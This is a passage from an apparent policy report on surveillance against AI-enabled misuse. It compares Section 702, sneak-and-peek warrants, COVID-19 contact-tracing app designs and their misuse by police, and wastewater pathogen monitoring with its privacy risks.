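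The government says that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from Section 702 (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). That figure measures how much officials use the material, but not how many attacks it has prevented or how much of it they could have obtained in other ways. *The surveillance law Congress can't quit* (CyberScoop, 2026) reports that supporters and critics could not agree on what the program's statistics showed. The evidence that Section 702 is useful is still much stronger than the evidence for the phone program, because the Board examined both and reached opposite conclusions about their value.

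#### Searches for Americans

If an American writes to a foreign target, the agencies collect that message too. They cannot target the American under Section 702, but they can later search the stored messages for the American's name or email address without a warrant.

The Brennan Center, an advocacy group, lists baseless searches of Section 702 data for protesters, members of Congress, journalists, and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The agencies had justified collecting the data by the need to watch foreigners, but none of these searches has an obvious connection to foreign intelligence. They are the clearest examples of mission creep under Section 702.

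The number of searches has since fallen sharply. The FBI used 119,383 search terms for Americans in 2022, a low of 5,518 in 2024, and 7,413 in 2025, according to *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, a government fact sheet. ODNI attributes the lower numbers largely to technical and policy controls and to greater caution by FBI staff after Congress tightened the rules in April 2024. About 3,900 of the terms in 2025 concerned people the FBI was already investigating, and almost 800 were mainly meant to protect the person searched for, such as a possible victim of a cyberattack.

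These figures count search terms, not people. One American may account for ten terms, and if only one term in a batch of fifty concerns an American, the FBI counts all fifty. But Goitein (2026), testifying for the Brennan Center, told Congress that the FBI had failed to track all of its searches and that the true number could be much higher.

The 2024 law that tightened the search rules also broadened the program. Goitein objects that it greatly increased the range of American companies and organizations that the government can compel to help. The law also added international drug trafficking to the definition of foreign intelligence. In February 2025, the special court refused the first application to use Section 702 for this purpose because the procedures did not set a strict enough standard for information about Americans. It approved an amended version in April. A system that grew out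 of the response to terrorism thus gained a new use, though Congress and the court approved it openly, unlike the improper searches.

Whether searches for Americans need a warrant is disputed. *Section 702*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the government may read information it already lawfully holds, just as the FBI can look at a suspect's tax returns. The special court has agreed four times that an FBI search is not a separate event under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. But in February 2025 a federal district court became the first to find that a warrant is required. The case was on appeal when the Congressional Research Service (2026) described it.

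#### The lapse of June 2026

Section 702 expired for the first time on 12 June 2026. *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a failed House vote during a dispute over who should lead the intelligence agencies. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Democratic support had collapsed after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist who had worked on mortgages, as the agencies' temporary head. The immediate cause was therefore distrust of the people who would hold the power, not a finding that the surveillance was ineffective.

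Collection has continued anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that court approvals remain valid until their own expiry dates, and that the special court reportedly approved another year of collection in March. The agencies can therefore keep collecting until 17 March 2027. In November, senior intelligence officials asked Congress to restore the law, and some members hoped to do so through the annual defense bill. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that more than 25 civil society groups objected and asked for a warrant requirement. Congress had not settled the matter by mid-November.

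If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, based on evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. ODNI counted 606 targets under such orders in 2025, against nearly 350,000 under Section 702. The agencies could probably obtain more individual orders, but hardly hundreds of thousands. Two senior Republican senators have asked the administration to look for other ways to collect the intelligence and, if necessary, to draft an executive order that fills the gap.

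### Delayed-notice search warrants

Police who search a home normally have to tell the occupant. With a delayed-notice or "sneak and peek" warrant, they can enter while nobody is there, look around and take photographs. They generally may not take anything, and they must tell the occupant within thirty days unless a judge allows a longer delay. Secrecy stops a suspect from fleeing or destroying evidence, but the suspect cannot challenge the search until notified.

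Section 213 of the Patriot Act gave these warrants a clear basis in federal law. A judge has to approve each search of a particular place, so the warrants are not a surveillance-heavy defense, but their history shows how police used a power that Congress granted in response to terrorism.

| Fiscal year | Official count | Drug cases | Terrorism cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 11,129 requests, including extensions | most | 51 (0.5%) |
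| 2016 | 15,241 requests, including extensions | 82% | 71 (0.5%) |
| 2020 | close to 20,000 warrants | over 70% | fewer than 250 investigations |

The 2013 figures come from an analysis by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported by Common Dreams (2014). The 2016 figures come from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Report of the Director of the Administrative Office*, and the 2020 figures from the Congressional Research Service's *The USA PATRIOT Act at 20* (2021). The 2020 row counts warrants but not extensions, so comparing it with the 2016 row does not give the exact growth. Requests for warrants alone rose 85 percent, from 9,191 in 2016 to 16,987 in 2023. Drugs accounted for 72 percent of the 2023 warrants, according to the Administrative Office's *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2023*.

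Judges rarely refuse, denying 35 of the 15,241 requests in 2016 and 73 of the 16,987 warrant requests in 2023. This may be because judges approve too easily or because investigators bring them only strong cases, but the figures don't show which.

Section 213 never limited warrants for secret searches to terrorism. It covers evidence of any federal crime, and two leading court cases on such searches before 2001 concerned suspected methamphetamine labs. The Electronic Frontier Foundation sees the numbers as proof that a power for exceptional cases has become an everyday tool, but the police did what the text allowed. Legislators who want a power used only for the emergency that prompted it have to write that limit into the law.

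### What made the powers shrink

Only a small circle of officials could object to the bulk phone program while it was secret. It ran under court orders for about seven years before Snowden's leak, and for two more before Congress banned it. The courts were also slow to act, because people could hardly sue over a program they did not know about. The Board's review gave reformers strong evidence but did not end the program by itself.

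Sunset clauses mattered because they made surveillance powers lapse unless Congress renewed them. A deadline forced the reform of 2015, and deadlines ended the successor program's legal authority in 2020 and Section 702 in 2026. Congress gave Section 213 no expiry date. A 2005 law added some restrictions, including annual public reports and a ninety-day guideline for extensions, but the power has remained in force and its use has grown. This comparison only suggests that sunset clauses made the difference, because Section 213 warrants also attract less opposition than mass collection.

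An expiry date does not always lead legislators to narrow a surveillance power. The 2024 renewal of Section 702 tightened the search rules but also widened collection. Officials can also warn that people will die if a power lapses, which makes it risky for a legislator to vote against renewal.

The NSA was able to shut down the phone program. No other part of government depended on it, and there was no sign of greater danger to the country afterward. Section 702 would be harder to give up because so much of the president's briefing depends on it. A surveillance system may therefore be hardest to remove when it works well, which makes it harder to judge a system by its survival alone.

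### How far this applies to AI misuse

Monitoring could still be worthwhile against AI misuse despite its poor record against terrorism, because a single success could prevent far more harm. Suppose a government is willing to spend $10 million to save one life. The $100 million spent on the second phone program would then be justified if it saved ten people. Against an engineered pandemic that would kill a million people, a system with the same price would break even if it lowered the probability of the pandemic by 1 in 100,000.

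That calculation leaves out the harm to liberty. The same reasoning would also support almost any proposed system, because no record of results could confirm or refute a reduction of 1 in 100,000. And the same $100 million might reduce the danger more if the government spent it on vaccines or air filters.

Some of these methods would work better against AI misuse than others. Phone records helped analysts find the associates of someone they already suspected. A person who uses an AI model in place of expert accomplices may have no such associates, and nobody may suspect that person. Section 702 would suit some threats better, because the agencies already use it against foreigners who spread weapons of mass destruction and against cyberattacks on American infrastructure. But they cannot use it to target a US citizen or anyone inside the country.

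Screening DNA orders looks for a dangerous transaction instead of a suspicious pattern of contacts, so the failure of the phone program is weak evidence about whether screening would work. The failure does support the earlier point that a search for rare plotters is more likely to succeed when it starts from a group in which they are more common.

The political lessons probably carry over better than the figures on effectiveness, although they come from one country and a few well-known powers. A government that fears a pandemic will have at least as much reason to keep its methods secret, and to renew them, as one that fears a bombing. It will also find it harder to tell when a system has failed. After seven years with almost no results, the Board could reasonably conclude that the phone program was not worth keeping. But a system meant to stop one catastrophic attack in fifty years might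 catch nobody in its first seven even if it worked. Its operators would need some other test, such as sending it harmless imitations of the attacks it is supposed to catch.

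## What did COVID-19 tracking achieve, and where did the data go?

The surveillance built after 11 September 2001 searched for a few hidden plotters, so years could pass without a result to measure. COVID-19 tracking was easier to evaluate because infections were far more common and infected people fell ill or tested positive within days. Researchers could count how often a system had flagged the right people. They can also compare what happened to the data, because governments built very different systems for the same task at almost the same time.

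COVID-19 tracking was meant to help with contact tracing, which means finding people who have been near an infected person so they can quarantine or get tested before infecting others. Health workers had long done this through interviews, but interviews take time, and patients cannot name strangers who were on the same bus.

### Two designs for a tracing app

Most tracing apps used Bluetooth, a short-range radio. Each phone broadcast a random-looking code and stored the codes it received from phones nearby. The codes changed often, so a shop with a receiver could not follow one phone from day to day. The designs differed in who created the codes and where they were matched.

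Suppose Ana sits beside Ben on a bus and tests positive two days later. Under a central design, such as Singapore's TraceTogether, this happens:

1. Ana and Ben register, and a government server gives each of them a permanent identifier linked to a phone or identity number.
2. The server turns each identifier into short-lived codes and sends them to the phones.
3. On the bus, each phone stores the other's code.
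4. After her test, Ana uploads the codes her phone has received, including Ben's.
5. The server converts Ben's code back into his identifier, and health officials contact him.

Google and Apple announced a decentralized system for iPhones and Android phones in April 2020. It closely resembles one of the designs that Troncoso, Payer and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing*, proposed. Here the steps are different:

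1. Each phone creates a secret random number, called a seed, every day and calculates that day's codes from it.
2. On the bus, each phone stores the other's code.
3. After a health authority confirms her test, Ana can choose to upload her own recent seeds.
4. Every phone downloads the seeds of infected users at least once a day, recalculates their codes and compares them with the ones it has stored.
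5. Ben's phone finds a match and warns him.

Under the central design, Ana uploads the codes she received, which reveal whom she met. Under the decentralized design, she uploads only the data needed to reproduce the codes she sent, which reveals nothing about Ben.

The seeds work because the calculation is easy in one direction and practically impossible in the other. Troncoso and colleagues write it as

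codes = PRG(PRF(seed, label)).

The function PRF scrambles the seed together with a fixed public label. PRG then stretches the result into a long string, which the phone cuts into separate codes. If each code lasts 15 minutes, a phone needs 24 × 60 / 15 = 96 codes a day. Anyone who has the seed can recalculate all 96, but nobody can work out the seed from the codes alone or use them to tell that two codes came from the same phone.

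The two designs therefore expose different information:

| Who is looking | Central design | Apple-Google design |
|---|---|---|
| Health authority | The app users whom an infected person met and, after many uploads, a map of who meets whom | Infected users' codes, plus the day, length and signal strength of a warned user's contact |
| Police with access to the server | The same map, and a way to link codes to people | Infected users' codes, without names or meetings |
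| A technically skilled user | Sometimes, which acquaintance was infected | The same, more easily, because the phone can show when the contact took place |

Troncoso and colleagues were comparing their own design with its rivals, but Singapore's government confirmed their main point. Balakrishnan (2021), in *TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration*, told parliament that nobody could decrypt the codes a user had exchanged once the server had deleted that user's registration details, which means the server could decrypt them until then.

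Because the system was decentralized, health officials could not use it to find places where infections clustered, and researchers had only anonymous totals to study. The design also gave Google and Apple influence over public health policy. According to their *Exposure Notifications Frequently Asked Questions* (2020), only public health authorities could use the system, and the authorities' apps could not request location data. These rules protected users from their governments, but voters had no say in them.

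### Did the tracing prevent infections?

The app for England and Wales used the Apple-Google system and has had unusually detailed evaluations. *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App* (Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues, 2021) covers its first three months, from late September to December 2020. About 16.5 million people, or 28 percent of the population, used the app regularly, and it sent about 1.7 million warnings. About 6 percent of the people it warned later reported a positive test, similar to the 6.9 percent rate among close contacts found by human tracers.

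Wymant and colleagues estimated the number of infections the app prevented in two ways. They first modeled its effect using the number of warnings, the share of warned people who were infected, how quickly warnings arrived and how well people quarantined. This gave 284,000 cases prevented, with a range of 108,000 to 450,000. They also statistically compared neighboring districts that had similar case numbers before the launch. Districts where more people used the app had fewer cases afterwards, which implied that it had prevented 594,000 cases (317,000 to 914,000). About 1.9 million cases did occur, so the app prevented 13 percent of the cases that would have occurred without it on the lower estimate and 24 percent on the higher.

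The study was observational, and people who install a tracing app may also be more careful in other ways. Wymant and colleagues checked for this and found that later app use was already associated with case numbers before the launch. The association disappeared when they grouped districts by their earlier case numbers, though other differences may have remained. After an autumn update made the app send nearly three times as many warnings per case, the difference between neighboring districts grew, which provides some further support for the app's effect. Unlike the model's estimate, this statistical comparison would not rise automatically with more warnings.

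*Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* (Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues, 2023) extended the model to the app's first full year and estimated that the app prevented about 1 million cases, 44,000 hospital cases and 9,600 deaths (range 4,600 to 13,000). The researchers could not repeat the comparison between districts, because people were traveling more and many had become immune. The estimate therefore depends on assumptions about behavior, for which they had little data. For instance, they assumed that a warned person cut risky contacts by 60 percent at first and by 40 percent after the Delta variant arrived. Some of the researchers worked for the health agency that ran the app.

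The app sent 7 million warnings that year, or about 730 for each death prevented. Most of the people it warned never reported a positive test. Even so, saving 4,600 lives would be a far better result than any the reviews found from the bulk collection of American phone records.

Israel tried a much more intrusive method. In March 2020, its government authorized the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, to trace contacts with a phone-tracking tool built for counterterrorism. Nobody had to install anything or give consent. The service worked out where a patient's phone had been over the previous two weeks and which other phones had been within two meters of it for at least 15 minutes. The health ministry then texted the owners of those phones to tell them to quarantine.

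The State Comptroller of Israel's audit, *Use of Security Service's Tech Capability to Assist with Epidemiological Studies*, found that by early August 2020 the Shin Bet had identified 499,577 contacts of 43,250 patients. About 3.5 percent of these contacts tested positive, a figure that later rose to 4.6 percent. About 24 percent of the contacts whom patients had named in interviews tested positive.

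That gap exaggerates the tool's weakness, because interviews are good at finding family members, who often catch the virus from each other. The health ministry put the tool's rate at 7.3 percent after removing family members and duplicates. Many infections also went unrecorded, because only about 21 percent of the people who received a quarantine text had taken a test, according to Shwartz Altshuler and Aridor Hershkovitz (2020).

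The tool found patients whom interviewers had missed. Shwartz Altshuler and Aridor Hershkovitz reported that 31 percent of infected people were found only through the Shin Bet, about the same share only through interviews, and 17 percent through both. By December, Israel's Intelligence Ministry put the share found by surveillance alone at 7 percent (Thomson Reuters Foundation, 2021). Interviewing had improved by then, but the ministry may also have counted differently.

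About 40 percent of the quarantine orders that officials examined turned out to be unjustified, according to Verfassungsblog's *Tracking Citizens* (2021). The tool might, for example, match people who had been on different floors of the same building. According to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court limits Shin Bet coronavirus surveillance*, one Supreme Court justice said the tool had sent around 400,000 people into unnecessary quarantine. The deputy health minister claimed it had saved 500 lives. If both figures are right, about 800 people had to quarantine needlessly for every life saved.

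The two countries had different rules on who could get a test, so the rates are only roughly comparable. Still, there is no clear sign that a compulsory system run by a security service identified infected people better than a voluntary app that collected no names.

### Police, security services and protesters

From mid-2020, several of Singapore's ministers promised that TraceTogether data would be used only to trace COVID-19 contacts. On 4 January 2021, a junior minister corrected them in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used* (Tan, 2021), telling parliament that the Criminal Procedure Code let police obtain any data for a criminal investigation, including data from the app. Police had already obtained TraceTogether data in a murder case. By the time Tan spoke, 78 percent of the population was taking part in the programme, Mothership (2021) reported.

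According to the Malay Mail (2021), Balakrishnan, the minister in charge, said he had not thought of the Code when he gave his assurance. The government had published the app's source code, and programmers around the world had inspected it, but they could not have found the police power there because it came from a separate law.

The government apologized but kept its access to the data. In February 2021 it brought an urgent bill to parliament that restricted police use of the data to serious offenses, but also wrote into law a use that ministers had earlier ruled out. The opposition politician Lim (2021) argued in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* that ministers could have avoided the furor by being clear from the start.

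Police in Western Australia obtained the names, phone numbers and arrival times of 2,439 people who had checked in at a drag race where a gunman killed a biker gang leader (Burke, Federman and colleagues, *Police seize on COVID-19 tech to expand global surveillance*, Associated Press, 2022). The state's premier had promised that only contact tracers would see such data. Detectives solved the murder with footprints, phone tracking and a confession. Police in Queensland and Victoria also sought check-in data, and lawmakers in both states later tightened the rules.

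In Germany, many bars and restaurants registered their guests with a commercial app called Luca. It encrypted contact details twice, so that neither the venue nor the health office could read them alone. The law allowed this data to be used only for contact tracing. In late 2021, a man died after a fall outside a bar in Mainz, and police looking for witnesses asked the local health office for the guest data. The office entered a fictitious infection into the system, the bar released its records, and police received the details of 21 guests. Prosecutors later apologized and admitted that they had no legal basis for using the data.

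The Mainz case shows how structured transparency, the safeguard Bostrom suggested, can fail. Luca required consent from both the bar and the health office, but the bar had little reason to doubt the office's request, and the office was willing to help the police.

In May 2021, during clashes at Jerusalem's Al-Aqsa Mosque, the Shin Bet also used its tracking tool to text "We will hold you accountable" to people it suspected of violence. Civil rights lawyers estimate that hundreds received the message. Some recipients had only been working nearby. The service told a court there had been a clear security need. Israel's attorney general upheld the tool's use in 2022 but conceded that a few messages had reached the wrong people.

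This is weaker evidence of mission creep than the cases in Singapore and Australia, because the Shin Bet had the tool before the pandemic and was using it for security again. Burke and colleagues also do not report that the Shin Bet drew on patients' data for this, and its rules required it to delete that data after 14 days.

China's health codes gave officials a more direct form of control. An app showed each person a green, yellow or red code, and in many cities people needed green to board a train or enter a supermarket. In June 2022, customers of several banks in Henan province traveled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to protest because they could not withdraw their savings. One of them, Xu Zhihao, had tested negative for COVID-19, but his code turned red when he scanned it at the station, and police took him to a basement to quarantine. A government inquiry found that officials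 had given red codes to 1,317 people, many of whom had planned to protest, and the city disciplined five officials.

The Henan officials could stop a protest by changing the color of people's health codes, because stations and shops were already checking them. They didn't need to read anyone's messages or make arrests. A system that controls access can therefore threaten distributed power even if it stores very little about each person.

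### How much did the design matter?

None of these cases involved data from the Apple-Google system. Germany is the closest comparison, because its national warning app used that system while Luca kept lists of guests. The police and the laws were the same for both apps, but police could get names only from Luca, because the national app's server held no record of who had been at the bar.

The international pattern is weaker evidence because countries that chose the decentralized design may also have had stricter courts or more cautious police, and some misuse may have gone undiscovered. The design also protected only the data inside the app. Health offices still had test results and interview notes with names on them, and police could ask for those.

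Even with these limits, the evidence favors designs that never collect the sensitive data. Singapore's assurances failed because another law overrode them, and German officials ignored a legal ban. In either situation, officials cannot get a list of contacts from a server that does not have one. The English results show that such a design can bring a large health benefit, although nobody has shown that it works as well as a central system with the same number of users.

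This lesson applies only partly to AI misuse. Ben's phone could warn him privately because he had a reason to act on the warning. Someone planning an attack would ignore a private warning, so a system meant to stop attackers has to alert somebody else.

### Which systems ended

Several tracking systems shut down. Singapore stopped uploading Bluetooth data from TraceTogether in April 2022. For much of the time before it deleted the data, it kept users' registration details so that it could restart the system quickly if a dangerous new variant appeared. By February 2024 it had deleted the personal data from TraceTogether and from its check-in system, and had dismantled the servers. Techgoondu's *Contact tracing data deleted in Singapore but audit will add transparency* (2024) argued for an independent check of the deletion.

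The one exception to deletion was the data from the murder case, which police will keep indefinitely because the conviction could face a legal challenge many years later, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024). Once police use health data as evidence, deleting it on schedule may be unfair to the defendant.

Australia shut down its national app, COVIDSafe, in August 2022 after it had found only two cases that other methods had missed. Intelligence agencies had "incidentally" collected some of its data, though an official inspector found no evidence that they had decrypted or used it. The app for England and Wales closed in 2023 even though it had worked.

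Israel's Supreme Court ruled that phone tracing could continue only if parliament passed a law authorizing it. The resulting law let the government authorize tracing for up to 21 days at a time, but the government renewed the authorization almost automatically. The law was due to expire in January 2021, but parliament dissolved over an unrelated budget dispute, which triggered a constitutional rule extending expiring laws. In March 2021, the court limited the tracing to patients who refused to tell interviewers about their contacts. Ravia and Hammer (2021) reported in *Israeli High Court Orders Gov't to Minimize Cellular Network-Based Tracking* that parliament then ended the tracing altogether. The government revived it for a few days that November, when the Omicron variant appeared.

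The systems that ended served a single purpose, and few other agencies depended on them. Most deleted data automatically after a few weeks, so there was less data left to dispute when they closed. People could also see the emergency passing as vaccines spread and restrictions lifted. Monitoring against AI misuse might never reach such a point, because a year without incidents would not show that the danger had gone.

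General-purpose tools have lasted longer. Police in the Indian city of Hyderabad used tablets to photograph people without masks, and the same tablets could compare faces with a database of criminals. India's use of facial recognition had been growing since 2014, and the pandemic gave police a new reason to use it. China's government announced the end of its national travel code in December 2022, but cities and provinces had their own codes. Police in Heilongjiang province had sought a system that could search anyone's COVID-19 test results nationwide.

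There is little evidence from 2025 and 2026 on which COVID-19 tracking systems are still running. Britain's official COVID-19 inquiry has recommended better systems for collecting and sharing data before the next emergency. In *Pandemic surveillance*, a December 2025 opinion article, Sampson writes that AI will almost certainly be used to monitor the next global outbreak, and asks who will make sure that the monitoring stops. Sampson is a former British surveillance camera commissioner and now a director of Facewatch, a facial recognition company.

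## Does monitoring for disease outbreaks threaten civil liberties?

Officials can monitor for outbreaks without learning anyone's name, because they only need to know whether a germ is spreading in a city, whereas contact tracing has to reach particular people. Monitoring that pools data in this way has done little known harm to civil liberties, and its benefits against natural disease alone probably cover its cost. The risk grows when officials sample small groups, keep human DNA, or link the results to records about individuals. Screening orders for synthetic DNA differs from outbreak monitoring because it involves named customers from the start.

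### From sewage to alarm

CASPER, a network of American laboratories, has published the largest public collection of untargeted sewage sequencing data. Justen, Rushford and colleagues (2026), in *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States*, describe 1,206 samples from 27 sites that serve 13 million people. SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning* explains how the network, which SecureBio helps to run, turns a sample into an alert. With the AI review that SecureBio has since added, the steps are roughly these:

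1. A treatment plant collects sewage, typically in small amounts over a day.
2. A laboratory concentrates the viruses and sequences the genetic material. This produces about a billion pairs of "reads," which are short fragments of genetic code.
3. Software compares the reads with known pathogens and raises an alert if it finds a dangerous one.
4. Other software looks for signs of genetic engineering.
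5. An AI model deals with the clear-cut flags, and human experts examine the rest.
6. The team informs the local health department.

The fastest alert so far, for measles in a sample from 9 March 2026, took seven days, according to SecureBio (2026). SecureBio hopes to cut the delay to five days and eventually three. The delay matters because an outbreak that doubles every three days grows fivefold in a week.

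The method can be very sensitive. Poretsky's *Detection of a Single Measles Infection Using Untargeted Ultra-Deep Metagenomic Sequencing* reports one infection detected among more than a million people in a Cook County, Illinois, sewershed (the area that drains to one treatment plant). SecureBio cautions that nobody has checked how many other measles cases the network missed.

False alarms are also much less harmful here than in a search for plotters. The software flags fragments of genetic code, so a mistake wastes some of an analyst's time but puts nobody under suspicion. The AI review has cut the human workload by about 80 percent. One flagged sequence came from a harmless engineered virus, which the team traced to vaccine research at a monitored site. Sewage can therefore reveal what a laboratory is working on without revealing anything about its staff.

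### How early, and at what price?

The cost of detecting a virus by sequencing sewage depends on how rare the virus is among the other genetic material. Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues, in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, compared sequencing data from earlier studies with local infection rates. If 1 percent of a city caught SARS-CoV-2 in a week, a billion sequencing reads would include about 240 from the virus at the highest rate seen in those studies, and fewer than one at the lowest. Differences between sewers and between laboratory methods probably explain much of the gap.

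They then estimated the yearly cost of monitoring one site well enough to collect 100 reads of a virus before a given share of people had caught it:

| Virus and method | Before 1% are infected | Before 0.01% are infected |
|---|---|---|
| Like norovirus, untargeted | $52,200 to $141,000 | $141,000 to $5.91 million |
| Like SARS-CoV-2, untargeted | $144,000 to $11.8 million | $1.98 million to over $1 billion |
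| Like SARS-CoV-2, with a capture panel | $69,100 to $101,000 | $69,100 to $287,000 |

In a city of a million people, the two columns correspond to 10,000 and 100 infections. Norovirus is cheaper to detect because infected people shed so much of it in their stool. A capture panel, a set of molecular probes that pull out chosen viruses before sequencing, makes detection much cheaper, but only for those viruses, and it may make unexpected ones harder to find. The cheapest systems are therefore poorly suited to detecting a newly designed pathogen.

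The price of metagenomic testing is falling. Adalja, Cicero and colleagues report in *U.S. Genomic Surveillance* (2026) that a program in Houston can run the tests for as little as $500 a sample. At that price, testing two samples a week would cost about $52,000 a year per sewershed, or $52 million for a thousand of them. They do not estimate how many people would catch a new virus before such a system detected it. Monitoring for entirely novel engineered threats still happens only on a very small scale, mostly with private money.

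#### Travelers and air

Testing at airports can detect a virus as it enters a country. IFP, an American think tank, proposes spending up to $100 million a year on a national metagenomic system. Of this, $44 million would pay for nasal swabs from travelers at 20 airports, and $10 million for testing airplane wastewater at six. IFP estimates from simulations that the swabs would reveal a new respiratory virus before 0.015 percent of air travelers had caught it, and the wastewater tests before 0.04 percent had. These are shares of travelers, so they aren't directly comparable with the city figures above.

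Human viruses are easier to detect in airplane wastewater than in city sewage because airplane wastewater has not passed through miles of pipe full of bacteria. McLaren (2026), in *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses*, found that these viruses were typically about 13 times more abundant in the airplane samples. If one person in a thousand had COVID-19, detecting the virus would take about $75 of sequencing with airplane wastewater, compared with $1,000 with city sewage. The comparison used four days of samples from one Boston airport and one treatment plant. A pooled airplane sample also contains waste from far fewer people, so it is more likely to miss a rare infection.

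Air sampling can detect germs that people breathe out, but only from those who pass near the sampler, so it suits hospitals and other busy indoor spaces better than whole cities. The BioWatch network's outdoor samplers test for a short list of known agents and have a history of false alarms.

Collecting more personal data does not necessarily give earlier warning of an outbreak. *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* (Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to detect a new virus in a simulated population resembling a deployed military force. In the main scenario, environmental sampling, the least intrusive method, detected the virus sooner than symptom reports or wearable sensors that track each person's body. Its lead shrank for diseases that spread fast or nearly always cause symptoms, and these results come only from a model.

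### The case from natural disease

Biosecurity researchers argue that pooled monitoring would be worth having even if nobody misused AI. Adalja and colleagues write that sewage results helped health officials choose antibody treatments that worked against local variants during the pandemic. In Houston, sewage testing detected measles before doctors reported any cases. *Progress and Expansion of the National Wastewater Surveillance System, United States, 2020–2024* credits the national system with some of the first detections of Omicron variants.

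*The value of environmental surveillance for pandemic response* models a COVID-like pandemic and estimates that a warning five days ahead of symptom reports would cut first-year deaths from 149 to 134 per 100,000 people. The estimated net benefit is $1,450 per person, with a range of $609 to $2,740.

For 340 million Americans, that is about $490 billion. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) spent about $360 million a year on genomic surveillance from 2020 to 2025. At that price, the system would break even if it gave such a warning once in about 1,400 years. If the true benefit were a tenth as large, it would need to give one in about 140 years, which is still plausible given the pandemics of 1918 and 2020.

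The benefit could well be smaller than the model suggests. *Quantitatively assessing early detection strategies for mitigating COVID-19 and future pandemics* estimates that early-detection systems would have found COVID-19 only 0.4 weeks (about three days) sooner, but HIV 110 weeks sooner, because HIV spreads for years before people fall ill. An attacker who wanted a pathogen to spread unnoticed might choose one with a similar delay before symptoms, so sewage monitoring could be more valuable against such an attack than against another COVID-19.

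A warning is also useful only if someone acts on it. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) cautions that without decision rules and trained staff, the new technology could become "an expensive data generator." Adalja and colleagues found that some programs are not connected to the local officials who would have to respond, and that some airport results do not routinely reach the nearest city.

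Even so, the evidence favors the pooled systems. *Economic evaluation of wastewater surveillance in Ontario, Canada* also found sewage monitoring cost-effective across a range of COVID-19 scenarios, counting only the benefits against COVID-19.

American sewage monitoring shows little sign of becoming impossible to stop. CDC funding for genomic surveillance fell to about $155 million in 2026, and the president's budget request for 2027 is $70 million. The current danger is that the system will shrink when the emergency money runs out.

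### Where individuals come into view

The clearest evidence that stray human DNA in sequencing data can identify people comes from individual stool samples. Inside Precision Medicine describes how Yukinori Okada of Osaka University and colleagues used the few human reads left in the gut data of 343 people. When they also had the participants' genetic profiles, they re-identified people with 93.3 percent sensitivity. They correctly predicted the sex of 97.3 percent of the samples and the ancestry of 98.3 percent.

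City sewage is much harder to use in this way, because it mixes fragments from thousands or millions of people. The CDC describes the chance of identifying someone from it as small and theoretical. The agency says that a match would require the person's DNA profile, and that it holds no such profiles. But police forces in many countries have DNA databases, so this safeguard depends on who can get the sequencing data.

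Deleting the human reads does help. *Protecting patient privacy in metagenomic sequencing studies* reports that a better filter disrupted the identification of stool donors. However, Sarhan, Antonello and colleagues (2025), in *Human mitochondrial DNA in public metagenomes*, found that human mitochondrial DNA often survives the filtering. Maternal relatives share this DNA, so it rarely identifies one person, but it can narrow a search. Any filtering mistake is hard to undo once the data is public. CASPER has already released 1.3 trillion reads, and IFP wants the government to publish new data within 24 hours, after removing human material.

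The size of the group matters even if no human DNA remains. SecureBio found mumps virus in sewage downstream from an international airport and matched it exactly to a vaccine strain used outside the United States. It concluded that the virus probably came from someone vaccinated shortly before flying in. The sample didn't identify the traveler, and nobody tried to find them, but an official with passenger lists and vaccination records might have been able to narrow the search to a few people.

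Sampling wastewater from airplanes and single buildings raises the same problem. McLaren found that human sequences, like human viruses, were more abundant in airplane wastewater, and far fewer people contribute to each sample. CASPER's sites include several New York hospitals. Massive Science warns that sampling further up the pipes can single out and stigmatize neighborhoods or racial groups. Adalja and colleagues add that sequencing could reveal how common HIV or drug use is in a community that never agreed to the test.

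#### What has actually happened

The best-known police uses of sewage concern drugs. According to Distillations, a magazine about the history of science, Australian law enforcement agencies study sewage to see whether crackdowns on fentanyl and methamphetamine have reduced consumption. Australia set up the program to measure drugs, so this isn't mission creep from disease monitoring. Police in the Chinese city of Zhongshan went further and used sewage readings to help find and arrest a drug manufacturer.

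Identifying someone can hurt them even when the purpose is medical. Distillations recounts how researchers tracked down a woman who carried a disease. The researchers wrote that publicity had turned her from a respected citizen into "a social pariah."

None of these cases involved police identifying a person from human DNA in pooled city sewage, though better technology could make that more realistic.

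#### The rules

The CDC removes any human sequencing reads that the sender has not already deleted. It publishes results from sewersheds with fewer than 3,000 people, from single institutions or from tribal communities only if local authorities agree. These limits are sensible, but the 3,000-person rule does not stop anyone from sampling a smaller group or sharing the results privately.

Adalja and colleagues call for explicit national policies on privacy, storage and oversight. The Singapore case is a reason to put such protections into law.

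### When AI joins the data together

Sewage data can show that a virus is spreading but not whether the virus makes people seriously ill. Hospital data can show this, which is a good reason to combine the two, and AI makes combining them easier.

The AI systems in OpenAI's plan would look for anomalies across "structured and unstructured data," ranging from clinical to open-source information. Whether this threatens privacy depends on the form of the data. If hospitals send only the daily number of patients with severe pneumonia, the combined data still describe a city rather than individual patients. The data become personal if hospitals send a separate record for each patient, because software can then link that record to others about the same person. Removing the name may not prevent this if the record still contains an age, a postal code and a date of admission.

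Outbreak monitoring that uses open-source data can become surveillance of individuals sooner. A count of internet searches for "fever" describes a population, but a social media post about a sick child usually comes from an identifiable account. An AI system that collects such posts is monitoring individuals, even if its operators only want a map of outbreaks.

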